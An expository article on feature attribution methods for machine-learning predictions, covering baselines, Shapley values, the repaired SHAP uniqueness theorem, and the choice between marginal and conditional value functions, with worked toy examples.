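# Feature attribution for explaining model predictions: SHAP and contextual decomposition

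## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to input features?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, or group of features, a score for how much it contributed. The model takes an input, such as a loan application, a sentence or a photograph, and returns a number as its prediction, such as a credit score or the probability that a film review is positive. The features are the parts of the input that can receive a score, such as the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the regions of an image. Developers use these scores to debug models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also describes their use by a doctor who wants to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

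SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in 2017, computes such scores for any kind of model. Contextual decomposition, introduced in 2018, computes them for words and phrases in one kind of neural network. Both methods have a difficulty that arises even in a model with two features.

### The comparison input

Suppose a lender's model computes a credit score by starting at 500, adding 2 points for every $1,000 of yearly income, and subtracting 3 points for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $20,000 gets 500 + 120 − 60 = 560. How much did income contribute to this score?

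One answer is that income contributed 120 points, because somebody with the same debt and no income would score 440. But few loan applicants have no income, so we could instead compare with a typical applicant, who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and scores 570. Income contributed 20 points relative to that person, and minus 40 relative to somebody who earns $80,000. Even the sign changes, though the model and the applicant stay the same, so we can't say how much income contributed without first choosing a comparison.

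A method compares the prediction against a reference input, or a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. An attribution is additive if its scores, added to a base value, equal the prediction. With the typical applicant as the baseline, the base value is 570, income gets +20 and debt gets −30, for a total of 560. With an all-zero baseline, the base value is 500, income gets +120 and debt gets −60, which also adds up to 560.

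Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people who blame a cause compare what happened, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without it. For object recognition networks, they propose a completely black image, on which the prediction is roughly neutral. This is a reasonable default, but a method that multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even when the black parts of the picture reveal what the object is.

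Other fields call for other baselines. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of each sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to compare an image with inputs on which the classifier is exactly undecided. Each of these baselines turns "why this prediction?" into a different question, and none of them is the true baseline.

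### One prediction, many predictions, and the world

An attribution concerns one input, so it can disagree with a ranking of features over a whole dataset. For example, an applicant whose income is exactly typical gets an income score of zero against the typical baseline, although income matters a great deal to the lender's model in general. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same point about explanations that are faithful near one input, since a feature may be important there and unimportant overall, or the reverse.

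Interest in explaining single predictions grew as models became more complex. Lundberg and Lee (2016) observed in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that one list of coefficients describes a linear model for every input, while a complex model has no such summary and is easier to describe one prediction at a time. Explanations of single predictions can still be combined to study the whole model. Lundberg and Lee explained many predictions of a model that estimates from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, lined the explanations up side by side, and found that marital status was the strongest predictor. They took this as a hint that many people had reported a couple's joint income.

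That hint goes beyond the attribution. The scores describe how the model uses marital status, while the explanation about joint incomes is a guess about how the data arose. The guess may well be right, but the scores cannot confirm it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that reading them as causal effects requires assumptions that users rarely state. In the lender's case, an extra $10,000 of income raises the score by 20 points, but the formula could be wrong about whether the extra income makes the applicant more likely to repay.

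Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was informative about the classifier, showing that nobody should deploy it, but worthless as an account of atheism.

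### Why linear models are easy and interactions are not

The lender's model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. An extra $10,000 of income therefore raises the score by 20 points whether the applicant owes nothing or $50,000. Once the user has chosen a baseline, each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline value, and the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

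Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive this as the SHAP value for a linear model with independent features, with each feature's average as its baseline value. (They also give the model's constant term as the base value, which looks like a slip. In the lender's example 500 + 20 − 30 makes 490. The sum only comes to 560 if the base value is 570, the prediction for the typical applicant.)

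Additivity alone does not determine this answer, even here. Bach and colleagues construct a rule for linear classifiers that divides the whole prediction in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to the lender's model, it gives income about 373 points and debt about 187. These add up to 560, but debt gets a positive attribution even though it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues present the rule as a warning that attributions can have the right total and still mean nothing sensible.

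The sensible attribution is obvious in a linear model, but not when features interact, meaning that part of the effect on the prediction arises only when several features are present together. A simple example is a model that multiplies its two features, f = x₁ × x₂. The output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0), so there is a difference of 1 to distribute between the features.

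Removing either x₁ or x₂ by setting it to zero makes the output fall from 1 to 0. Judged by removal, each feature is responsible for the whole output, and the two scores add up to 2. If we instead start from the baseline and put the features in one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the credit each feature gets depends on the order. The splits (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all add up correctly. The even split looks fairest, but that is a judgement about fairness that the model's behaviour does not settle.

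The baseline matters more here than in the linear case. Sarpong and Commey work through the same function with (1, 0) as the baseline. The first feature already has its final value, so only the second changes, and it receives all the credit.

Features can also substitute for each other. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input is set to zero, because the other is enough. There is again a total of 1 to explain, but removing features one at a time gives neither of them any credit, whereas for the product it counts the same credit twice.

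### Methods available by 2017

Several methods were in use before SHAP and contextual decomposition, and they deal with these toy cases differently.

Leave-one-out is the removal test from the examples above. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied it to text classifiers by erasing one word at a time and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative. For example, in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the network did better without "skip".

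Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the DeepLIFT method described below, describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Gradient times input therefore uses an all-zero baseline, even if the user didn't choose one.

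Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. It then multiplies each average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. Computing them takes roughly 20 to 300 calls to the network.

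LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random subsets of words or image patches, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. This explanation is an approximation, and there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

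DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the real input and a reference input and computes how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then passes these differences back layer by layer from the output to the input in a single backward pass, so that the contributions to each neuron add up to that neuron's difference.

Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the prediction itself. In its basic form, it divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that the method reduces to gradient times input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear.

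Gradient times input fails in the same way as leave-one-out on the product and the capped sum. The slopes at (1, 1) are both 1 for the product, which gives a total of 2, and both 0 for the capped sum, whose output is flat there. Integrated gradients gives ½ and ½ in both cases because it averages the slopes along the path from the baseline to (1, 1). DeepLIFT also splits the capped sum evenly.

Researchers can agree on what a function computes and still disagree about what credit should mean, so careful methods sometimes give different attributions. Take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider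 it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give everything to the smaller input, as the basic DeepLIFT rule also does, because both inputs matter to a minimum. They added a second rule partly to fix this.

The methods also differ in what they need from the model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer that works for any classifier, which they call model-agnostic. LIME and leave-one-out are model-agnostic because they need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, but they must run the model many times. LIME took about ten minutes to explain one image prediction of Inception, a large network from Google. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are model-specific because they use the activations and weights inside a network. The two gradient methods need slopes, so they are of little use for a decision tree, whose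 output changes in steps.

### What the two papers set out to do

Lundberg and Lee's complaint in 2017 was that nobody quite knew how these methods related to one another, or when to prefer which. They wanted a common theory. Their starting point was to treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

where each z is a switch that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, each φ is that feature's score, and φ₀ is the base value. They found that six existing methods produce explanations of this form: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and three that already drew on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They then argued that three plausible requirements leave only one acceptable set of scores within this class, namely the Shapley values, once there is a rule for what the model outputs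 when features are missing.

The form is linear in the switches, whatever the model does with the features, so it can misrepresent interactions. For the product with a zero baseline, the even split gives g = ½z₁ + ½z₂. This matches the model when both features are present and when both are missing, but when only one is present it gives ½ and the model gives 0. Any additive explanation of a pure interaction that is right in the first two cases must be wrong in at least one of the cases with a single feature present. A reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell this model from one that averages its features.

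*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry a running state from each word to the next. Much of these networks' accuracy comes from how they combine words, but earlier methods scored only individual words and so lost this information. Contextual decomposition lets the user choose a phrase, then splits the network's output into a part that comes from that phrase alone and a remainder that involves everything else.

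The motivating example for contextual decomposition is "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. The phrase is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile in a simple linear model of the same task. The four earlier methods in the comparison, including leave-one-out and integrated gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because the sentiment of the whole phrase affected the word's score. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. It relies on the LSTM's internal equations, so unlike LIME, it cannot treat the model as a black box.

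## Why does SHAP use the Shapley value?

When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which we add them. The Shapley value averages this credit over every order. Lundberg and Lee justify using it with a theorem based on three conditions, but the theorem also requires a fourth that they thought they could leave out.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. *Shapley values*, a university lecture (Covert and Lee, 2022), uses the example of a company, with employees as the players and profits as the earnings. Applying the rule requires knowing what every possible subset of the employees, called a coalition, would have earned. The value function v gives the earnings v(S) of each coalition S. For a prediction, the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features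 in S are present.

With n features there are n! orders in which to add them. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i joins the features that came before it:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

Many orders put the same set S in front of i. We can arrange the members of S in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so grouping these orders gives a sum over coalitions:

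φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S.

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on Lundberg and Lee's paper, gives an example with hypothetical probabilities. An analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: the worker has no dry cough, has a fever, and has a positive nasal swab.

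| Facts the analyst knows | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| No cough | 5% |
| Fever | 20% |
| Positive swab | 96% |
| No cough, fever | 15% |
| No cough, positive swab | 93% |
| Fever, positive swab | 99% |
| All three | 98% |

The fever adds 10 percentage points if the analyst learns of it first, but 3 if the analyst already knows only the swab result. The subset formula gives weights of 1/3 to the empty coalition, 1/6 to each single fact, and 1/3 to the pair. For the fever, the weighted sum is 10/3 + 10/6 + 3/6 + 5/3, or about 7.2 points. The swab gets 84.2 points and the absence of a cough gets −3.3. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the 88 points between 10% and 98%.

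Shapley derived his rule from four axioms. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), interchangeable players get equal shares (symmetry), a player who never changes the earnings gets nothing (null player), and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games (additivity). According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies his axioms for superadditive games, in which two separate groups never earn less together than they do apart. Predictions often aren't superadditive, since two features can cancel each other out. But uniqueness also holds over all value functions, which is how Sarpong and Commey state the result.

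In 1985, H. Peyton Young found a different set of axioms that leads to the same rule. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Lundberg and Lee build on Young's version.

### From payoffs to predictions

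Researchers applied the Shapley value to statistical models well before SHAP. Lipovetsky and Conklin used it in 2001 to measure the importance of features in linear regression when the features are correlated, which makes the coefficients hard to interpret. Their method trains a separate model on every subset of the features, so ten features require 1,024 models, and then compares the models' predictions.

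In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single predictions of any classifier by assigning each feature a contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's expected output and its actual prediction. To avoid retraining the model, they filled in missing features with values from the training data, and they sampled coalitions instead of evaluating all of them. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick proposed Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for measuring how much an input, or a group of inputs, influences an output under a specified intervention. It includes a sampling method for Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee describe as nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. Sarpong and Commey think the framework matters because it separates the question of which influence the user wants to measure from the question of how to estimate it.

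Researchers had already proposed explaining predictions with Shapley values before the 2017 SHAP paper. That paper added the claim that the case for Shapley values extends to methods that were not based on game theory.

### What the six methods have in common

Lundberg and Lee began by writing six methods in the same additive form. The methods differ in what they do when a feature is switched off.

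| Method | What happens to a missing feature | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A word's count becomes zero; an image patch takes the average of its neighbours | A weighted linear fit |
| DeepLIFT | It takes a reference value that the user picks | Differences passed back through the network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | It takes the value zero | The prediction passed back through the network |
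| Shapley regression values (Lipovetsky and Conklin) | A new model is trained without it | The Shapley formula |
| Shapley sampling values (Štrumbelj and Kononenko) | Values from the training data stand in for it | Sampled Shapley values |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Much the same as for Shapley sampling values | Sampled Shapley values |

This unification is valid, but it requires little of a method. Any method that returns a base value and one number per feature can be written in this form, however it computes them. Sarpong and Commey add integrated gradients to the class and point out that its members share this form but differ in how they compute the scores.

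Those differences can be large. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree that used ten features, once with LIME's weighting and once with the weighting that yields Shapley values, and some effects reversed direction. The shared form is therefore not enough to justify preferring one set of scores, so Lundberg and Lee's second step was to give a reason for the choice.

### Three conditions

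Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up to the model's actual prediction. This excludes leave-one-out, which counts the credit for a product of two features twice. It also excludes the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight. In the COVID-19 example, the Banzhaf value gives the fever 7 points, the swab 84 and the absence of a cough −3.5, for a total of 87.5 instead of 88. The gap is small here, but a user who wants a full account of the prediction can't explain the missing half point.

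Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is missing from the input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the review. All six methods satisfy it. Lundberg and Lee include it mainly because the game-theoretic results assume that every player is available, whereas an input can lack some features from the start. Missingness is easy to confuse with Shapley's null player axiom, which concerns a feature that is present but never affects the output.

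Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity applied to models. If adding feature i raises a new model's output by at least as much as it raises the old model's, whichever other features are present, then i's score must be at least as high in the new model as in the old one.

This excludes, for example, a rule that divides the output in proportion to what the model outputs with each feature alone. The old model outputs 1 with either of two features alone and 4 with both, so the rule gives each feature 2. The new model outputs 1 with the first feature alone, 3 with the second alone and 6 with both. The first feature still contributes 1 on its own and 3 when added to the second, but the rule now gives it only 1.5 because the output with the second feature alone has risen. The Shapley value gives the first feature 2 in both models.

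Consistency matters most when somebody compares models. A developer who retrains the lender's model and sees the score for income fall will conclude that the new model relies on income less. An inconsistent method can show such a fall even when the model relies on income more. In a company, Young's condition also gives employees a reason to contribute more, but this benefit doesn't apply to features because they don't respond to incentives.

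Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 states that only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions, once there is a rule for the model's output on each coalition. They conclude that the other methods in the class must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy, so on this argument it must be inconsistent. (The formula printed with the theorem has the wrong weights. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a case in which the output is 2 and the scores add up to 1. Lundberg and Lee list the misprint in their errata, and the formulas above are the correct ones.)

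### Why only one solution remains

Lundberg and Lee's first example shows how the conditions allow only one answer. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has exactly one symptom, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. How should we divide the score of 2 between fever and cough for a patient with both?

Whichever symptom comes first adds 5, and the second one takes away 3. Each symptom comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

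We can reach the same answer from the conditions alone. The sickness score is a sum of three terms: 5 if there is a fever, 5 if there is a cough, and −8 if there are both. We first consider a smaller model with only the last term. The two symptoms are interchangeable in it, so they get −4 each.

Next, we put back the 5 for fever. With or without a fever, adding a cough changes the output by the same amount as before, so consistency, applied in both directions, keeps the cough's attribution at −4. The output for both symptoms is now −3, so local accuracy leaves 1 for the fever. Finally, we put back the 5 for cough. With or without a cough, adding a fever changes the output by the same amount as before, so the fever's attribution stays at 1. The output for both symptoms is now 2, which leaves 1 for the cough.

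The same procedure works for any number of features, because every value function is a base value plus a sum of terms like these, one for each group of features. When a term is added, consistency determines the scores of the features outside its group, and local accuracy determines the sum of the remaining scores.

### The condition that went missing

The first step of this argument divided the −8 equally because the symptoms are interchangeable. This step assumes symmetry, which is not one of the three conditions in Theorem 1. Lundberg and Lee listed it in 2016 but dropped it in 2017, claiming that consistency implies it.

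Local accuracy, missingness and consistency don't single out the Shapley value. If we assign the whole −8 to the fever, the remaining steps still work and give −3 for the fever and 5 for the cough. These are the marginal contributions when the cough always comes first. Van Batenburg proves that a rule that uses one fixed order for every model satisfies all three properties. In his example, a model outputs 3 with two features, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. The features are interchangeable, but the rule gives one 2 and the other 1.

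The comment on the paper shows more generally that any weighted average of the orders satisfies the same conditions. It traces the error to a line in the proof that holds only if the names of the features cannot affect the explanation. It does not settle whether other kinds of solutions exist, but they are easy to construct. For example, we can take the Shapley values and, whenever two particular features are both present, add 1 to the first and subtract 1 from the second. This changes neither the total nor any comparison between models. The three conditions as written therefore allow a feature to receive credit even if the model ignores it.

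Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, but applying it to all features could force a present feature to have the same score as a missing one, which is zero, even when the present feature accounts for the whole output. Van Batenburg therefore applies both symmetry and consistency only to present features, and proves that the Shapley values are then the unique solution. The correction has spread slowly, and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still presents the theorem with three conditions.

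None of this changes the numbers that SHAP computes, but their justification now depends on the user wanting to weight all orders equally. The comment gives a reason why some users might not. Clinicians rarely take a swab before they ask about coughs and check for fever, so an analyst may care most about the orders in which the swab comes last. In those orders, the fever gets 10 points instead of 7.2, because it still adds information at that point. The comment argues that the order of recruitment is arbitrary in a company, since the cost of hiring someone can be subtracted from the profit they bring. But the cost of a medical test is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so nobody can subtract one from the other, and the order of measurement often reflects that cost.

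This objection is good when information arrives in stages, but weaker for a model like the lender's, which reads every column at once. Equal weights are the natural default for such a model, and the comment accepts them as reasonable for debugging a model.

### Do people agree with the Shapley value?

Lundberg and Lee also tested their choice on people. Their second example is a story about three men who together earn a prize of $1 for each question that the best scorer among them answers correctly. The first man gets 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so the prize is $5.

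If the first man joins before the second, he brings in $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second man joins before the first, he brings in $4 and the first adds $1. The third man never adds anything. Their average contributions are $3, $2 and $0.

Lundberg and Lee recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people divided the credit for the sickness score, and another 52 divided the credit for the prize. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each group with the scores from SHAP and LIME, and for the prize also with those from DeepLIFT. They found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. The test depends on their assumption that a good explanation of a model should match the one given by people who understand it.

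The result is some evidence that the Shapley value assigns credit in a way that makes sense to people. But the sickness score is a weak test, because any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and divides the whole score between them must give 1 to each. That answer doesn't depend on consistency, the most distinctive of the conditions.

The prize is a better test because the men's scores differ. It rules out giving the whole $5 to the top scorer, for example, but not a simpler rule that many people might use, which is to divide the money in proportion to the scores. That gives $2.78 and $2.22, or $3 and $2 in whole dollars. The story may also have prompted participants to think about what the men deserved to be paid, which is a different question from why a model produced a number. Also, the most common answer may not have been given by a majority of participants.

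Both examples also give the output for every coalition, or make it obvious. The participants never had to decide what a missing feature means, and they could keep the whole model in their heads. Their agreement with SHAP therefore provides little evidence about whether people can use SHAP scores for a model with hundreds of features, which needs separate experiments.

### What somebody has to accept

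With symmetry restored, the theorem is correct, and it gives users who accept its premises good reason to choose Shapley values. Van Batenburg sees this as the advantage of arguing from axioms, because people can judge the conditions even if they don't find the formula intuitive. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that disputes over which attribution is correct are usually disputes over which axioms to prefer, and that it helps to have the axioms written down.

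One of the theorem's premises is that an explanation has an additive form, with a single number for each feature. The theorem identifies the best such numbers by its own standards, but it doesn't show that one number per feature is enough. In the sickness example, the fever gets a score of +1, which suggests that it raised the patient's sickness score. But if only the fever went away, the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5. The +1 is the average of the fever's effect without the other symptom (+5) and with it (−3), and it is close to neither. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the fever needs the −3, and someone who wants to know how the two symptoms combine needs all four outputs.

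Consistency is also contestable because it compares models only on coalitions, in which every feature is either fully present or missing. For example, with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, the functions min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 both output 1 when the two features are present and 0 for every other coalition. Consistency therefore requires the same scores for both functions, and the Shapley value gives each feature ½ in both cases.

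Integrated gradients also gives ½ and ½ for the product, but not for the minimum, because its scores also depend on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. This violates Lundberg and Lee's standard, but a user who thinks that behaviour is part of what needs explaining could equally see this as a flaw in the standard. Sarpong and Commey note that integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorems, which also start by fixing a class of methods and a path.

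The remaining premise is the value function, which determines the model's output when some features are missing. According to the comment, Theorem 1 holds for any such rule that returns the real prediction when all features are present. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the known features, since most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing, and they state that SHAP values are unique only relative to that choice. In practice they often simplify the expectation by treating the features as independent. Other rules can produce different Shapley values. For the product of two features, the baseline (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while (1, 0) gives it all to one feature, and both attributions satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry.

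## What does the model see when a feature is left out?

The lender's model, like most models, needs a value for every feature, so leaving out an applicant's debt means replacing it with some other figure. The value function is the rule for choosing that figure. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular rules. To write them down, let x be the input we want to explain, S the present features, R the remaining features, and X a row drawn at random from the data.

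The single-baseline rule fills the gap from one reference input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The marginal rule, which many authors call interventional, fills it from randomly drawn rows and averages the model's outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional rule also averages over rows, but only over those that agree with the input on the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose we know only that the applicant earns $60,000. If the baseline is the typical applicant, we fill in a debt of $10,000 and get a score of 590. The marginal rule averages the score over the debts of all applicants. Because the model is linear, this also gives 590 if the average debt is $10,000. But people who earn more may also borrow more. If applicants who earn $60,000 owe $14,000 on average, the conditional rule gives 578.

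### From the definition to the approximation

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional rule. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they offer two optional simplifications:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

≈ E[f(x_S, X_R)], if the features are independent

≈ f(x_S, E[X_R]), if the model is also linear

When features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, so the conditional and marginal rules coincide. When the model is linear, the average output equals the output for the average input. SHAP's definition uses the conditional rule, but the approximation that needs the least computation makes both assumptions, so it can use a single baseline, the average input. Lundberg and Lee connect SHAP to DeepLIFT in the same way, by treating DeepLIFT's reference input as the average input.

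The assumptions that features are independent and that the model is linear often fail. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that features in observational data are very rarely independent. And when a model is nonlinear, its prediction for the average input can differ from its average prediction. Suppose a model outputs x₁ × x₂, and both features are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. The average prediction is ½, but the prediction for the average input, (½, ½), is ¼.

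For a linear model with weights wᵢ and constant b, the marginal rule gives

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

because adding feature i always replaces wᵢE[Xᵢ] with wᵢxᵢ, whichever other features are present. The base value is the mean prediction, b + Σ wᵢE[Xᵢ], as Aas and colleagues give it, and not the constant b alone. The lender's scores of +20 for income and −30 for debt therefore stand even if income and debt are correlated.

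The conditional rule gives different attributions for the same linear model. Suppose applicants who owe $20,000 earn $58,000 on average, so the score with only the debt known is 556. Income adds 8 points if it comes first (from 570 to 578) and 4 if it comes second (from 556 to 560), so its attribution is the average, +6. Debt gets −16. The total is still −10, but the two attributions are closer together because each feature now gets some credit for what it reveals about the other.

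### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take this effect to its extreme. Their model has two binary features but uses only one of them: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the features are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), the two rules give these outputs:

| Features present | Conditional | Marginal |
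|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x₂ is the only feature present. Under the conditional rule, knowing that x₂ is 1 means x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Each feature therefore adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets ¼. Under the marginal rule, x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0.

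This is consistent with the null player axiom, which gives nothing to a player who never changes the earnings, because the axiom applies to the value function and x₂ changes the value function under the conditional rule. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) apply the requirement to the model itself, so that a feature that cannot affect the model's output should get a score of zero. The conditional rule doesn't meet this requirement. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

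The conditional rule can also reverse the direction of an effect. Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples is f = 100x + y, with the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally common. The output always rises with y, yet the conditional score for y is about +16 at (1, 0) and −8 at (1, 1). In these data, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y = 0 gets some of the credit for the effect of x.

### The causal argument for the marginal rule

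Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Observing that an applicant has a high income changes the debt we expect, but typing a higher income into the lender's form leaves the debt on the form unchanged. They argue that we should explain a model by asking what happens when somebody sets its inputs, which is what the marginal rule computes. The features outside the coalition keep their usual relationships with one another because their values come from the same row.

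An advantage of this argument is that it requires no theory of how income and debt affect each other in the world, only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong but the approximation in their software was right, which would mean that estimating the conditional expectation more accurately makes SHAP worse.

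They also tested the two rules on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone sensor data, and found that the marginal scores were closer to the truth. But they defined the truth as wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal scores were bound to be closer. Aas and colleagues report that their method approximates the "true Shapley values" more accurately, but they define the true values by the conditional rule. Neither comparison gives us a reason to prefer one rule to the other.

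### The objection from unrealistic inputs

The marginal rule can require running the model on combinations of values that never occur. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the features are always equal in the data, but to find the output with only x₂ present, we must run the model on (0, 1). This is harmless when we know that f = x₁, but the training data doesn't determine how a trained network behaves on such an input.

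Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give several demonstrations in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. For images of handwritten digits, the marginal rule keeps some pixels from one image and takes the rest from another, which produces pictures that don't look like any digit.

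Frye and colleagues' most convincing experiment used outliers. Each ordinary data point consists of 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five readings come from the opposite value, so those five features make it an outlier. The researchers trained a model that detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five highest scores. With the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer were wrong with the conditional rule.

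The marginal rule failed because it mixes rows with a hidden value of 0 and rows with a hidden value of 1, and the mixtures are outliers. This test is better evidence than the linear comparisons because its correct answer doesn't come from either formula. Only the correlations between features matter in this task, so it shows the marginal rule at its worst.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal score for sex fell to zero in the fine-tuned network, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues argue that the marginal rule hides a dependence on sex, because other features can stand in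 for it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme case from earlier work, in which models relied solely on sensitive features such as race for realistic inputs. Researchers made the scores for those features disappear by changing how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs.

I would separate these two cases. In the second, the model uses race for every real person, so a score of zero is misleading. In the census case, the zero may accurately describe a network that no longer responds to the sex column, even though its predictions still reflect information about sex.

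### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice should depend on what the user wants to explain. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the process that produced the data.

Their example for the marginal rule is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, replaced up to ten of them with their average values one after another, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was expected because in a logistic regression, the marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The result still confirms that the marginal rule suits people who want to know which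 inputs would change the model's output.

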